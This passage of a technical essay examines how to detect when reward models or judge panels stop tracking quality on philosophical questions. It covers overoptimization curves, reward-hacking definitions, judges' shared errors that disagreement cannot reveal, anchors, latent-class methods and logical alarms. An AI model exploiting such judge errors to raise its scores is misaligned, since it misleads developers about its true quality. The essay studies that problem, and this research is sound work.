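# Detecting when proxies stop tracking truth on philosophical questions without ground truth

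## How overoptimization is measured, and why the method fails in philosophy

Developers improve language models by training them to earn higher scores. In arithmetic or programming, the score can come from checking whether the sum is right or the program runs. In philosophy, it has to come from a judgment of the answer. Suppose a developer asks a model for short essays on whether humans have free will, has a second model grade each essay out of ten, and trains the first model to earn higher grades. Over a few weeks, the average grade rises from six to nine. The essays may be better philosophy, or they may only be longer and more confident, because the grader gives too much credit for both. The developer can't tell which by collecting more grades from the same grader, and nobody has an answer key to check the essays against.

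The grade in this story is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wants. A person or model that gives such scores is a judge, and a judge trained to output a number is a reward model. Proxies are just as common outside AI. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth lists test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. The usual warning about proxies is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the law from a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, through Keith Hoskin's rewording, to Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular.

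The adage leaves out how much optimizing is too much. Machine-learning researchers can measure that, but only if they have something closer to the truth than the proxy.

### Selection, training and distance

Two common ways to optimize answers against a judge are best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the top one without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of answers so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and the adjusted model writes the next batch.

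Both methods apply optimization pressure, which researchers usually measure as a distance from the starting model, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Each answer from the optimized model is some number of times more likely under that model than under the starting model, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for the best of 4 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and 10 for the best of 60,000.

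### The gold-model experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) produced the overoptimization curves that later work builds on. Paying people to grade answers at every level of optimization pressure would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It scored pairs of answers and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair. The researchers used 100,000 of these comparisons, with a tenth held back for validation, to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which played no part in the optimization. In general, a gold reward is a trusted measure of true quality that is kept out of training and used to check whether the proxy still tracks that quality.

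The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, turned and fell. Overoptimization is the stage at which more pressure still raises the proxy but no longer raises true quality, or lowers it. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting model's gold score to zero. The gold gain then follows

- for best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

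where α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the measured gold scores. The constants differ between the two methods and change with the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using runs up to n = 1,000 and only then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the fit out there was a real prediction. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

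Each peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times that distance. The gain falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to roughly 150 candidates. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, which corresponds to about 24 million candidates, so the top answer among that many would be no better, on average, than the model's first try.

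The constants α and β reflect different failures. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise, so the gold score keeps rising, but by only a fraction of the proxy's rise. That fraction is the gold variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. Gao and colleagues interpret the α term as a sign of this shortfall. The β term captures the downturn in the gold score, which they attribute mostly to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after length has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

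Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the KL distance on the horizontal axis is only suitable for comparing runs of the same method.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used this setup in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per question. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. In practice, this means K should grow in proportion to log M and no faster. Used as a stopping rule, this needs no gold reward, but it does need comparisons that reflect the true preference, if noisily. If the comparisons come from a judge with a systematic fault, adding more only makes the proxy reproduce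 that fault more exactly.

### Five answers and a flawed judge

The turn in the curve is easier to see in a case small enough to compute exactly. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) imagines a model that can give only five outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
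| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

This judge is decent, since it correctly ranks a, b and c, which make up 96% of the model's output. It makes mistakes only on two rare outputs. Among the free-will essays, c might be a careful essay and e a bizarre one full of the features the grader over-rewards.

Wahi applies pressure in three ways. One is best-of-n. Another multiplies each output's probability by e^(λ × proxy score) and rescales the results to sum to one, with λ setting the strength; this is an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a penalty on distance. The third is a stand-in for rewriting the model's prompt. It can shift the probabilities only along one fixed pattern and up to a set limit, which keeps it from settling entirely on e, and it ends at a true reward of 0.60. For best-of-n and reweighting, the numbers in the table give these averages:

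| Pressure | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Reweighting, λ = 6 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Reweighting, λ = 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Best of 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Best of 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Best of 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight candidates, output c wins 55% of the time, because a batch of eight usually includes a c and rarely includes an e. With a hundred candidates, 39% of batches include at least one e, and e wins whenever it appears. The judge is the same in both cases, but a larger batch is more likely to include an output it overrates.

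An initial rise in true reward is not guaranteed either. Wahi also tries a judge that gives the worthless but common output a score of 0.90. Picking whichever of two candidates this judge scores higher cuts the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.18.

A designer also can't expect to avoid overoptimization by choosing a safer proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the full range of possible behavior, a proxy meets this condition only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward or if one of the two is constant, which makes the proxy useless.

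### Decoupling, and the difference between a plateau and a fall

In the example, a correlation breaks down. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward over the behavior of a reference system, the "base policy". Optimization then leads to behavior that the base policy rarely or never shows, where the correlation can break down. In one of the paper's simulations, the goal is short commutes and the proxy is average traffic speed. The two correlate among ordinary drivers. But a controller optimized for speed has its autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves quickly while the drivers on the ramps never get to work.

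Decoupling occurs when optimization weakens an existing link between proxy and truth. In Wahi's example, the correlation between proxy score and true reward falls from about 0.93 under the starting probabilities to about −0.99 under the λ = 20 probabilities.

Laidlaw and colleagues speak of reward hacking only when the true reward drops below the base policy's, which is a stricter test than being past the peak. At λ = 20, the true reward of 0.40 is well below its best but still above the starting 0.31, whereas the best of 100, at 0.29, is low enough to count as reward hacking. Their own language-model experiment used a large reward model as the "true" reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37. A policy trained on the proxy without restraint scored only 9.16, while the best of those trained with a penalty on distance from the base policy scored 16.94, a small gain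 over the base.

A lost correlation does not by itself mean harm, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out the case where true quality and the proxy's error are both normally distributed and quality varies more than error. As the proxy threshold rises, the correlation among answers above it goes to zero while their average quality keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. The answers near the top are still good, but their scores differ too little to sort them by quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, tracks the running correlation between proxy and true reward during training. That correlation is therefore best read alongside the level of true reward, which is already needed to compute it.

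Whether quality levels off or drops matters more, because further optimization wastes computing time on a plateau but makes answers worse during a decline. The proxy score rises in both cases. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome for best-of-n depends on how often the judge makes extreme errors, assuming that true quality has a ceiling and that errors are independent of quality. With normally distributed errors, a very high score remains good evidence of very high quality, and selection keeps helping. With Laplace errors, whose extremes are somewhat more common, quality reaches a plateau. With heavy-tailed errors, whose extremes are more common still, the highest scores mostly reflect the largest errors, and quality falls back to that of an answer picked at random. It can fall further if the judge's errors are larger on bad answers than on good ones.

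The fall is not inevitable. In public pools of answers whose correctness is known, Gui and colleagues found few such failures, all in code generation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) allows for four shapes of the curve as pressure increases: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and decline from the first step. Good results at modest pressure are only weak evidence of good results at higher pressure, because a search over N candidates depends almost entirely on how the judge treats the top 1/N of answers. A fault confined to the top thousandth hardly shows until N is around a thousand.

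Whether maximizing a proxy helps or hurts also depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, two goods, happiness and beauty, compete for limited resources, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing it produces 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for someone who began with 3 units of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain for someone who began with 2 of each, a total of 4. By the same logic, optimizing for a crude judge's scores might improve a poor essay writer but make a good one worse.

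### Why the vertical axis is missing in philosophy

All of these results depend on someone knowing the true reward. Nobody knows it for conceptual questions, which *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines as questions that have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for reaching one, but on which people can make progress by weighing arguments. Examples are whether humans have free will, whether a given AI system is conscious and whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't qualify, because a checked proof would settle it, however long the proof takes to find. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question either. Many real questions are mixed. For example, assessing a set of voting axioms involves both the mathematical question of whether they are consistent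 and the conceptual question of whether they capture fairness.

For a conceptual question, the quantities in the formulas divide like this:

| Quantity | Available for an essay on free will? |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates n, distance d | Yes, from the sampling procedure or the models' own probabilities |
| Proxy score | Yes |
| Gold gain R(d), and so α, β and the location of the peak | No |
| The true-reward column in Wahi's example | No |
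| Correlation with true reward under the base policy (Laidlaw and colleagues) | No |
| Average true quality at each score rank (Gui and colleagues) | No |

In philosophy, a developer can still draw the horizontal axis and the proxy's curve, but not the curve for true quality, R. The coefficients α and β come from fitting R, so without it the developer can't locate the peak at α/(2β) for best-of-n or at e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The correlation definition has an even earlier problem, because it assumes that proxy and truth agreed before optimization. For essays on free will, nobody has established that a judge's scores tracked quality even then.

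The 2022 experiment could be run on philosophical questions with a very large judge as the gold model, but it would only show when the small judge's scores diverge from the large judge's. If both judges overrate the same thing, such as fluent prose that dodges the hard step of an argument, optimization could exploit that shared error and both scores would rise together. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend, including what they call "philosophically fraught issues". Laidlaw and colleagues met a version of it in practice. They did not train a language model on their "true" reward as a comparison because, with enough optimization pressure, that reward could be hacked too.

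One could also fit α and β on mathematics problems and use the same values in philosophy, but this would require evidence that the constants stay the same across subjects. They already change with the proxy's size and training data within a single subject.

Despite these problems, researchers can still gather evidence about philosophical quality. Cooper and colleagues hold that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions, so they had people rate several hundred critiques. But such ratings are noisy and contestable, so they fall short of a gold reward.

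### What a substitute detector must do

Without a gold curve, a developer needs another signal that the proxy has stopped tracking quality. This signal must appear before harm is done, be absent from healthy runs, and remain reliable under optimization pressure that could undermine it.

A simulation shows how demanding the first two are together. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) models a computing platform on which 60% of the reinforcement-learning runs overoptimize and 40% stay healthy, and compares rules for stopping runs early. Stopping at a fixed point caught every bad run, but also stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off, a rule that uses only the optimizer's own numbers, caught 38.3% of the bad runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. Stopping after two consecutive drops in a separate quality score caught 99.3% of the bad runs,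 with 1.5% false alarms. The simulation defines the quality score as the truth plus some noise, so the last result shows how useful such a score is, but philosophy lacks one.

Timing is also harder in philosophy. The successful rule reacts two checkpoints late, but this does little damage because the platform has saved the earlier version and the quality scores show that it is the best. Without such scores, a developer who received a late alarm about free-will essays would not know how far back to go. And if the judge's fault affects common answers, as with Wahi's second judge, quality declines from the first step, so there is no improved checkpoint to return to.

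False alarms also do harm in philosophy. A good new argument is by definition unusual, so a detector that flags essays that look unlike earlier ones would steer the model toward restating familiar positions. The developer might then mistake the lack of alarms for a sign that the model is safe.

Pressure on the detector itself is the hardest of the three to withstand. Suppose a developer using Wahi's first judge adds a detector that catches 99% of the e outputs, discards those, and keeps the highest-scoring answer left. Each draw then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being an undetected e. Among 8 candidates, the chance that at least one e gets past the detector is 0.04%. Among 60,000, the largest search in the 2022 experiment, it is 95%, and an e that gets past the detector gets the highest score. A detector with an excellent record on ordinary answers can thus fail almost every time on selected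 ones. This can happen even if nobody trains on the detector, as long as a developer keeps adjusting and rerunning the training until the detector stops flagging outputs.

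## Mathematical limits on what agreement between judges can show

The easiest check to add is another judge. Suppose four models instead of one grade the free-will essays. If their grades drift apart during training, some of them must be making larger mistakes than before, or different ones. If the grades stay close together, how much that should reassure the developer depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which kinds of error developers can detect from disagreement between judges and which they can't.

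### The parts of a score

Put the judges' scores on a common scale. For a given prompt (the question put to the model), judge j's score of an answer is then

r_j = q + b_j + e_j

where q is the answer's true quality, b_j is a prompt offset and e_j is an error. The offset is the same for every answer to the prompt. A judge might add half a point to every essay on free will, which inflates the scores but doesn't change which essay wins. The error varies from answer to answer and averages zero over the answers the model currently writes.

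In the simplest case the error has two independent parts, e_j = c + u_j. The shared error c is identical for all judges, as when all four overrate a fluent essay that skips the hard step of its argument. The judge-specific error u_j belongs to one judge, such as a weakness for historical anecdotes. If a developer averages the scores of J judges, the average error has variance

Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

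Averaging shrinks the judge-specific part and leaves the shared part untouched. The same formula can be written with σ², the variance of each judge's error, and ρ, the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the average error is then σ² divided by the effective number of judges,

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between judges, four judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Real panels lose most of their nominal size in this way. For example, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a panel of nine judges that had only two effective votes.

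Disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. If the judges have the same offset, its expected value is

E[D] = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

An answer's quality and the judges' shared error don't affect the measured disagreement, because each moves all the scores by the same amount and cancels when the mean is subtracted. If some judges mark more generously than others, that spread adds to the disagreement. So a panel can disagree about how generously to mark a question while agreeing on which answer is best.

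### The identification limit

Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores cannot reveal the shared error. The proof only needs addition:

1. Pick any property of answers and express it as a number h that averages zero. For an essay, h might measure how closely it sticks to common intuitions, compared with the average essay.
2. Replace true quality q with q + h.
3. Replace shared error c with c − h.
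4. Add up the parts. Since (q + h) + b_j + (c − h) + u_j = q + b_j + c + u_j, every judge gives every answer exactly the same score as before.
5. Any statistic computed from the scores is therefore unchanged, including their averages, correlations and disagreement. The average error, however, has changed by −h.

Collecting more scores doesn't help distinguish the two accounts, since both predict the same scores for every answer the judges could rate. Optimizing harder doesn't help either, because under both accounts the same answers are selected in each round, training produces the same model, and the proxy curve has the same shape.

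Because the choice of h is almost unrestricted, we can't tell from the scores alone whether higher-scoring answers are better or worse. Suppose h is minus twice the amount by which an answer's quality exceeds the average. The redefined quality then ranks the answers in reverse, so the panel's favorites are the worst answers. This is implausible for a sensible panel, but the reason to reject it has to come from outside the scores.

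Judges may agree because they all detect quality or because they share an error. In most subjects, one of these explanations is clearly implausible, but in philosophy both can be serious positions. Some philosophers think that fitting common intuitions is part of what makes a moral theory good, while others think that intuitions are often prejudices. If four judges all reward essays that respect intuitions, the first group will conclude that the judges are detecting quality, and the second that they share an error.

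The limit also holds for judges who only answer yes or no. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without further assumptions, nothing can be inferred from a panel's verdicts about the proportion of items that truly deserve a yes. Any pattern of verdicts could come from judges who produce it equally often for good and bad items, in which case the true proportion could be anything from 0 to 100%. Assuming that good items get at least as many yes votes as bad ones doesn't help, because the numbers could still be equal. Chen and colleagues also show that any method that always reports an interval and is valid at the 95% level in all these cases must report the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

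### Two worlds with the same scores

In the following example, four judges each have a judge-specific error with variance 0.5, and all the components are independent and normally distributed. In World A, quality has variance 1 and the shared error has variance 0.5. In World B, quality has variance 1.5 and there is no shared error. Step 2 of the proof turns World A into World B by reclassifying all of the shared error as quality.

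| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one judge's scores | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation between two judges' scores | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Effective number of judges | 1.6 | 4 |
| Variance of the average error | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Upper bound on expected overstatement, best of 32 | 2.08 | 0.93 |
| Expected overstatement, best of 32 | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| Expected true quality of the winner, best of 32 | 1.62 | 2.44 |

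A developer can observe the first three rows, which are identical. But deciding whether to trust the selected essay depends on the remaining rows, which differ.

The upper bound comes from Afrin and Shihab. In best-of-n selection with K candidates and the panel's average as the score, the winner's overstatement is the amount by which its score exceeds its true quality. Leave out the offset, which is the same for all candidates. The winner's error can't exceed the largest average error among the K candidates. If the tails of the average error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the expected value of that largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2 for any positive λ. Choosing λ = √(2 log K / v) makes this as small as possible, which gives

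expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

For K = 32 candidates, log K is about 3.47, so the bound is √(2 × 0.625 × 3.47) = 2.08 in World A and √(2 × 0.125 × 3.47) = 0.93 in World B. Squaring the number of candidates to 1,024 multiplies both bounds by only 1.41.

The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the winner also having the largest error. If the components are normally distributed, the expected overstatement can be calculated exactly. The winner's average score is about 2.64 above the mean in both worlds. Error accounts for 38% of the variance of the average score in World A and 8% in World B, and on average it accounts for the same fractions of the winner's lead.

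Selection still helps in World A, but much less than we would expect from the scores. Other worlds also fit these scores. If all 1.5 units of common variance were shared error, the four judges would agree just as well, but the winner would be no better than an essay chosen at random. If the shared error were larger on worse essays, higher scores would go with lower quality.

The √(2v log K) bound can fail even when v is right, because a variance doesn't rule out rare but huge errors. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that use earlier scores to choose the next candidates, but only if the errors stay centered and well behaved given everything the search has already found. Training against the judges can violate this condition by moving the model toward answers on which the judges' calibration fails.

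### Why an alarm means more than silence

Disagreement puts a lower limit on the error, though no amount of agreement provides an upper limit. The lower limit is Var(u)/J, the judge-specific part of the average error's variance, which equals expected disagreement divided by J − 1. In the example this is 0.375/3 = 0.125, which is the full variance in World B and a fifth of it in World A. If disagreement doubles and the offsets haven't changed, the lower limit doubles too.

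Optimization makes this worse because it favors errors that the judges share, which their disagreement can't reveal. If one of four judges overrates an essay by a point, the average score rises by a quarter of a point, but if all four do, it rises by a full point. Shared error accounts for 0.81 of the 1.01 points of overstatement in World A.

In this example, selecting the essay with the highest mean score doesn't change the expected disagreement between judges. When judge-specific errors are normal and independent, the spread of the scores around their mean is statistically independent of the mean. Expected disagreement is therefore 0.375 whether the essay is chosen at random or is the highest-scoring of 32 or of a million, while the overstatement keeps growing with the number of essays.

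Disagreement can rise if the search finds an answer on which one judge makes an extreme error, putting its score far from the others. It can also rise if training reaches unfamiliar kinds of essays that the judges misread in different ways. Either is a good reason to stop and investigate. But disagreement can also rise for innocent reasons, such as an original argument being hard to grade or one judge no longer making a mistake that the other three still make.

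Disagreement between judges can be much stronger evidence that a training run has gone bad than agreement is that it hasn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all training runs go bad and 80% of the bad runs exploit an error the judges share. A disagreement alarm goes off in 90% of the other bad runs, and in 5% of both healthy runs and shared-error runs. An alarm then raises the probability of a bad run from 50% to 81%, but silence only lowers it to 45%. If just 20% of bad runs exploited a shared error, silence would lower it to 22%. To interpret silence, the developer would need to know what share of bad runs exploit a shared error, which can't be determined from the judges' scores.

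Shared errors occur in practice. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of models that simulate people's answers, attributes 58% of error variance to errors the models share. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions, mostly because the models had learned the same convention.

Removing the judge who disagrees most is a risky response to disagreement. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) explains the risk for classifiers compared with their own majority vote. Errors that a classifier doesn't share with the majority count in full toward its disagreement with the majority, but errors it does share lower that disagreement. Ranking by agreement therefore favors classifiers that share a biased majority's errors. On a panel of philosophical judges, the outlier that a developer removes might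 be the only one that noticed a missing step in an argument.

### Adding two anchors

To get past the identification limit, a developer needs an assumption or evidence from outside the panel. An anchor is outside evidence about quality, such as an expert's rating. It can be noisy, but the noise causes a problem when there is only one anchor.

Suppose the anchor equals q + η, where η is the anchor's error. Subtracting the anchor from judge j's score leaves an apparent error of e_j − η. Because −η appears for every judge, it looks exactly like an error the judges share. In World B, if η has variance 0.5, the developer would estimate the variance of the average error as 0.625, which is the correct value for World A.

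A second anchor fixes this. Subtract each anchor from the panel's average score, which leaves ē − η₁ and ē − η₂ once the offset is removed, and multiply the two results:

(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = ē² − ēη₁ − ēη₂ + η₁η₂

If the anchors' errors average zero and are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, the last three terms average zero, leaving the true variance of the average error. Afrin and Shihab tested this in a simulation where the true value was 0.625, as in World A. As they raised the anchors' noise variance from 0 to 1, the one-anchor estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

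The anchors can be very noisy, which helps in philosophy, where expert ratings vary a lot. The independence requirement is harder to meet. If both anchors in World A overrate the same fluent essays as the judges do, the shared error cancels in each subtraction, and the method gives 0.125, the reassuring answer for World B. The identification limit applies again, now to the combined panel of judges and anchors.

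A developer might not find two suitable anchors for essays on free will. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge. The nearest equivalent for these essays might be a formal check that the conclusion follows from the premises, paired with blind ratings by experts. But a formal check doesn't measure whether the premises are plausible, so its error as a measure of overall quality could be large and systematic. The experts also learned to write and argue from many of the texts that the models trained on.

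Afrin and Shihab compared two real anchors, held-out reward models from different families. The models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two anchors that each equal true quality plus independent noise would correlate negatively only by chance, so at least one of these was not a valid anchor for open-ended answers.

The method also needs a lot of data to give a guarantee rather than just an estimate. Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers to the mathematics problems, and the safety margin for sampling error was about 0.61, far larger than the typical estimated variance of 0.017. They calculate that a useful guarantee would take around 100,000 pairs, which is more than most philosophy departments could rate.

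*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the anchors with the assumption that the strongest shared pattern of variation in a panel's scores reflects quality. It treats patterns that are weaker, or that affect only some judges, as faults such as a preference for length. This method reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. It cannot separate World A from World B, because in those worlds quality and shared error move all four judges' scores equally and so form a single pattern. Optimization could also make the assumption false, because once nearly every essay handles the standard arguments competently, the largest remaining differences may be in style. Where the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify quality, which brings back the need for an anchor.

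### Assuming that judges err independently

Doctors have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since they often have several imperfect tests and no perfect one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of individual clinicians without knowing which of their diagnoses were right. Their method treats the true condition as a hidden class and assumes conditional independence. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that, under this assumption, once you know an animal's true disease status, the result of one test doesn't help you predict the result of another.

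If judges' errors are independent, a developer can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose three judges label essays good or bad, half the essays are good, and each judge is right with the same probability p on good and bad essays. With independent errors, two judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If every pair agrees 82% of the time, p is either 0.9 or 0.1. The method must also assume that judges do better than chance, which rules out 0.1. The developer can then infer, without an answer key, that each judge is 90% accurate.

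Now suppose the judges respond to confident style instead, which they detect correctly 90% of the time, and that style is unrelated to quality. Every pair again agrees 82% of the time, and the method again gives an accuracy of 90%. That figure is correct for the hidden class the method has recovered, which is confident essays, but all three judges are no better than chance at judging quality.

Hui and Walter extended the approach in 1980 to tests applied in several populations with different rates of disease. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives their condition for having enough data, which comes from counting unknowns. With R tests and S populations, there are 2R error rates (a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each test) and S disease rates. Each population supplies 2^R − 1 independent proportions, one for each pattern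 of results except the last, which the others determine. The data can match the unknowns only if

S(2^R − 1) ≥ 2R + S, or equivalently S ≥ R/(2^(R−1) − 1)

Two tests need two populations, which give six proportions for six unknowns. Three tests need only one population, which gives seven proportions for seven unknowns. Neither case leaves any proportions for checking the assumptions. Four tests in one population give fifteen proportions for nine unknowns, which leaves six for checking them.

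Those spare proportions are a poor check. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504 situations with four tests, two of which made correlated errors. Standard diagnostics picked out the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the two independent tests 50% to 65% of the time. The model also tended to overestimate how well the correlated tests detected disease, typically by 9 percentage points. A developer who trusted such an analysis could give the most weight to the judges with the most errors in common.

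Conditional independence is most plausible when tests rest on different scientific principles, according to Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*. It fails, for example, when every test tends to miss mild cases. Judges of all kinds are likely to miss the same subtle fallacies in philosophy. Chen and colleagues list shared training text, benchmarks and alignment procedures among the further reasons language models err together. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges instead of assuming independence. That is more realistic, but the developer then has to choose a form of dependence. Koukounari and colleagues report that different choices lead to substantially different accuracy estimates, and that with ten or fewer tests the data can rarely show which choice is right. They recommend obtaining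 a gold standard for at least some of the cases, but none is available for philosophical questions.

Hui and Walter also assume that each test has the same error rates in every population. A developer might use essays from before and after training as the two populations, since the share of good essays probably differs between them. But overoptimization happens when the model finds answers that the judge misjudges more often than before, so the method would rule out by assumption the failure that the developer wants to detect. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so they can't in general be carried over from one AI agent to another.

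The same difficulty affects a more cautious method from Chen and colleagues, which allows any dependence between judges but requires error rates measured on cases with known answers. Suppose a judge accepts at least 90% of good essays and rejects at least 90% of bad ones. If it accepts 70% of a new batch, between 67% and 78% of that batch is good. If both minimums are only 60%, the range widens to between 50% and 100%. To use this method, a philosopher would still need essays whose quality was beyond dispute, and a reason to think that the error rates still hold for essays optimized to please the judge.

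### Logical alarms

The weakest useful assumption is that each item has a correct answer. If two judges compare the same pairs of essays and disagree on 30% of them, at least one judge is wrong on each of those pairs. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 30%, so at least one judge is wrong on 15% or more of all the pairs. This holds whether or not their errors are correlated.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this reasoning into an alarm. The developer sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether any possible answer key would put every judge at or above it. If none would, at least one judge must be below the minimum. The alarm can't show which judge that is, but it has no false positives as long as a correct key exists.

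The worked example uses 25 comparisons between chatbot answers, each labeled as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. One grader chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. If 8 of the comparisons were truly ties, the second grader could have labeled at most 3 of them correctly. The program repeats this check for all 351 ways of dividing 25 items among three labels.

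*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) reports that the alarm goes off for any required accuracy above 46% on every label. But if the answer key had 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties, both graders could be right at least two-thirds of the time on every label, so the alarm should not go off for any required accuracy up to two-thirds. The method is sound, but it is weaker on this example than the paper reports.

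These totals also ignore which items the judges disagreed about. Two judges who each chose A ten times and a tie ten times would look perfectly consistent, even if they never agreed on a single item. Corrada-Emmanuel also gives equations for item-by-item comparisons, which can catch such cases. No version of the alarm can catch judges who agree on the wrong answer, for example because they share a preference for fluent evasions.

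Philosophical judges can easily supply the labels this method needs, and the method allows their errors to be correlated in any way, but it is doubtful that a correct answer key exists. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that an alarm strictly shows only that no answer key lets all the judges meet the standard, which would also be true if there were no correct key. Two essays on free will may have different strengths, with no fact about which is better overall, so when judges disagree about which is better, neither has to be wrong.

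## Philosophical arguments about testing judgment without an independent standard

Philosophers were arguing about how to check judgments without an answer key long before language models existed. They test many of their theories against intuitions, which are judgments that seem true without conscious reasoning. If a theory of free will implies that a hypnotized man acts freely, most philosophers will count that against the theory, because it seems obvious that he doesn't. An intuition is used as evidence about a theory roughly as a judge's grade is used as evidence about an essay, and both raise the question of how anyone would know if they were wrong.

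### Cummins's calibration argument

Cummins (1998) begins *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* with the usual account of philosophical method. In reflective equilibrium, a philosopher adjusts general principles and judgments about cases, revising whichever seems less secure, until the two fit together. Cummins regards this as ordinary scientific method, since scientists also fit theories to observations and discard some observations as noise. But the comparison supports the philosophical method only if intuitions deserve the trust that scientists place in observations.

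Scientists earn that trust by calibrating their instruments. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins's answer is to point the telescope at something whose size, shape and distance people already know, and see what distortions it introduces. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, lists what Cummins would require of an answer key for intuition:

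- It gives access to the subject that the intuitions are about.
- It doesn't come from intuition.
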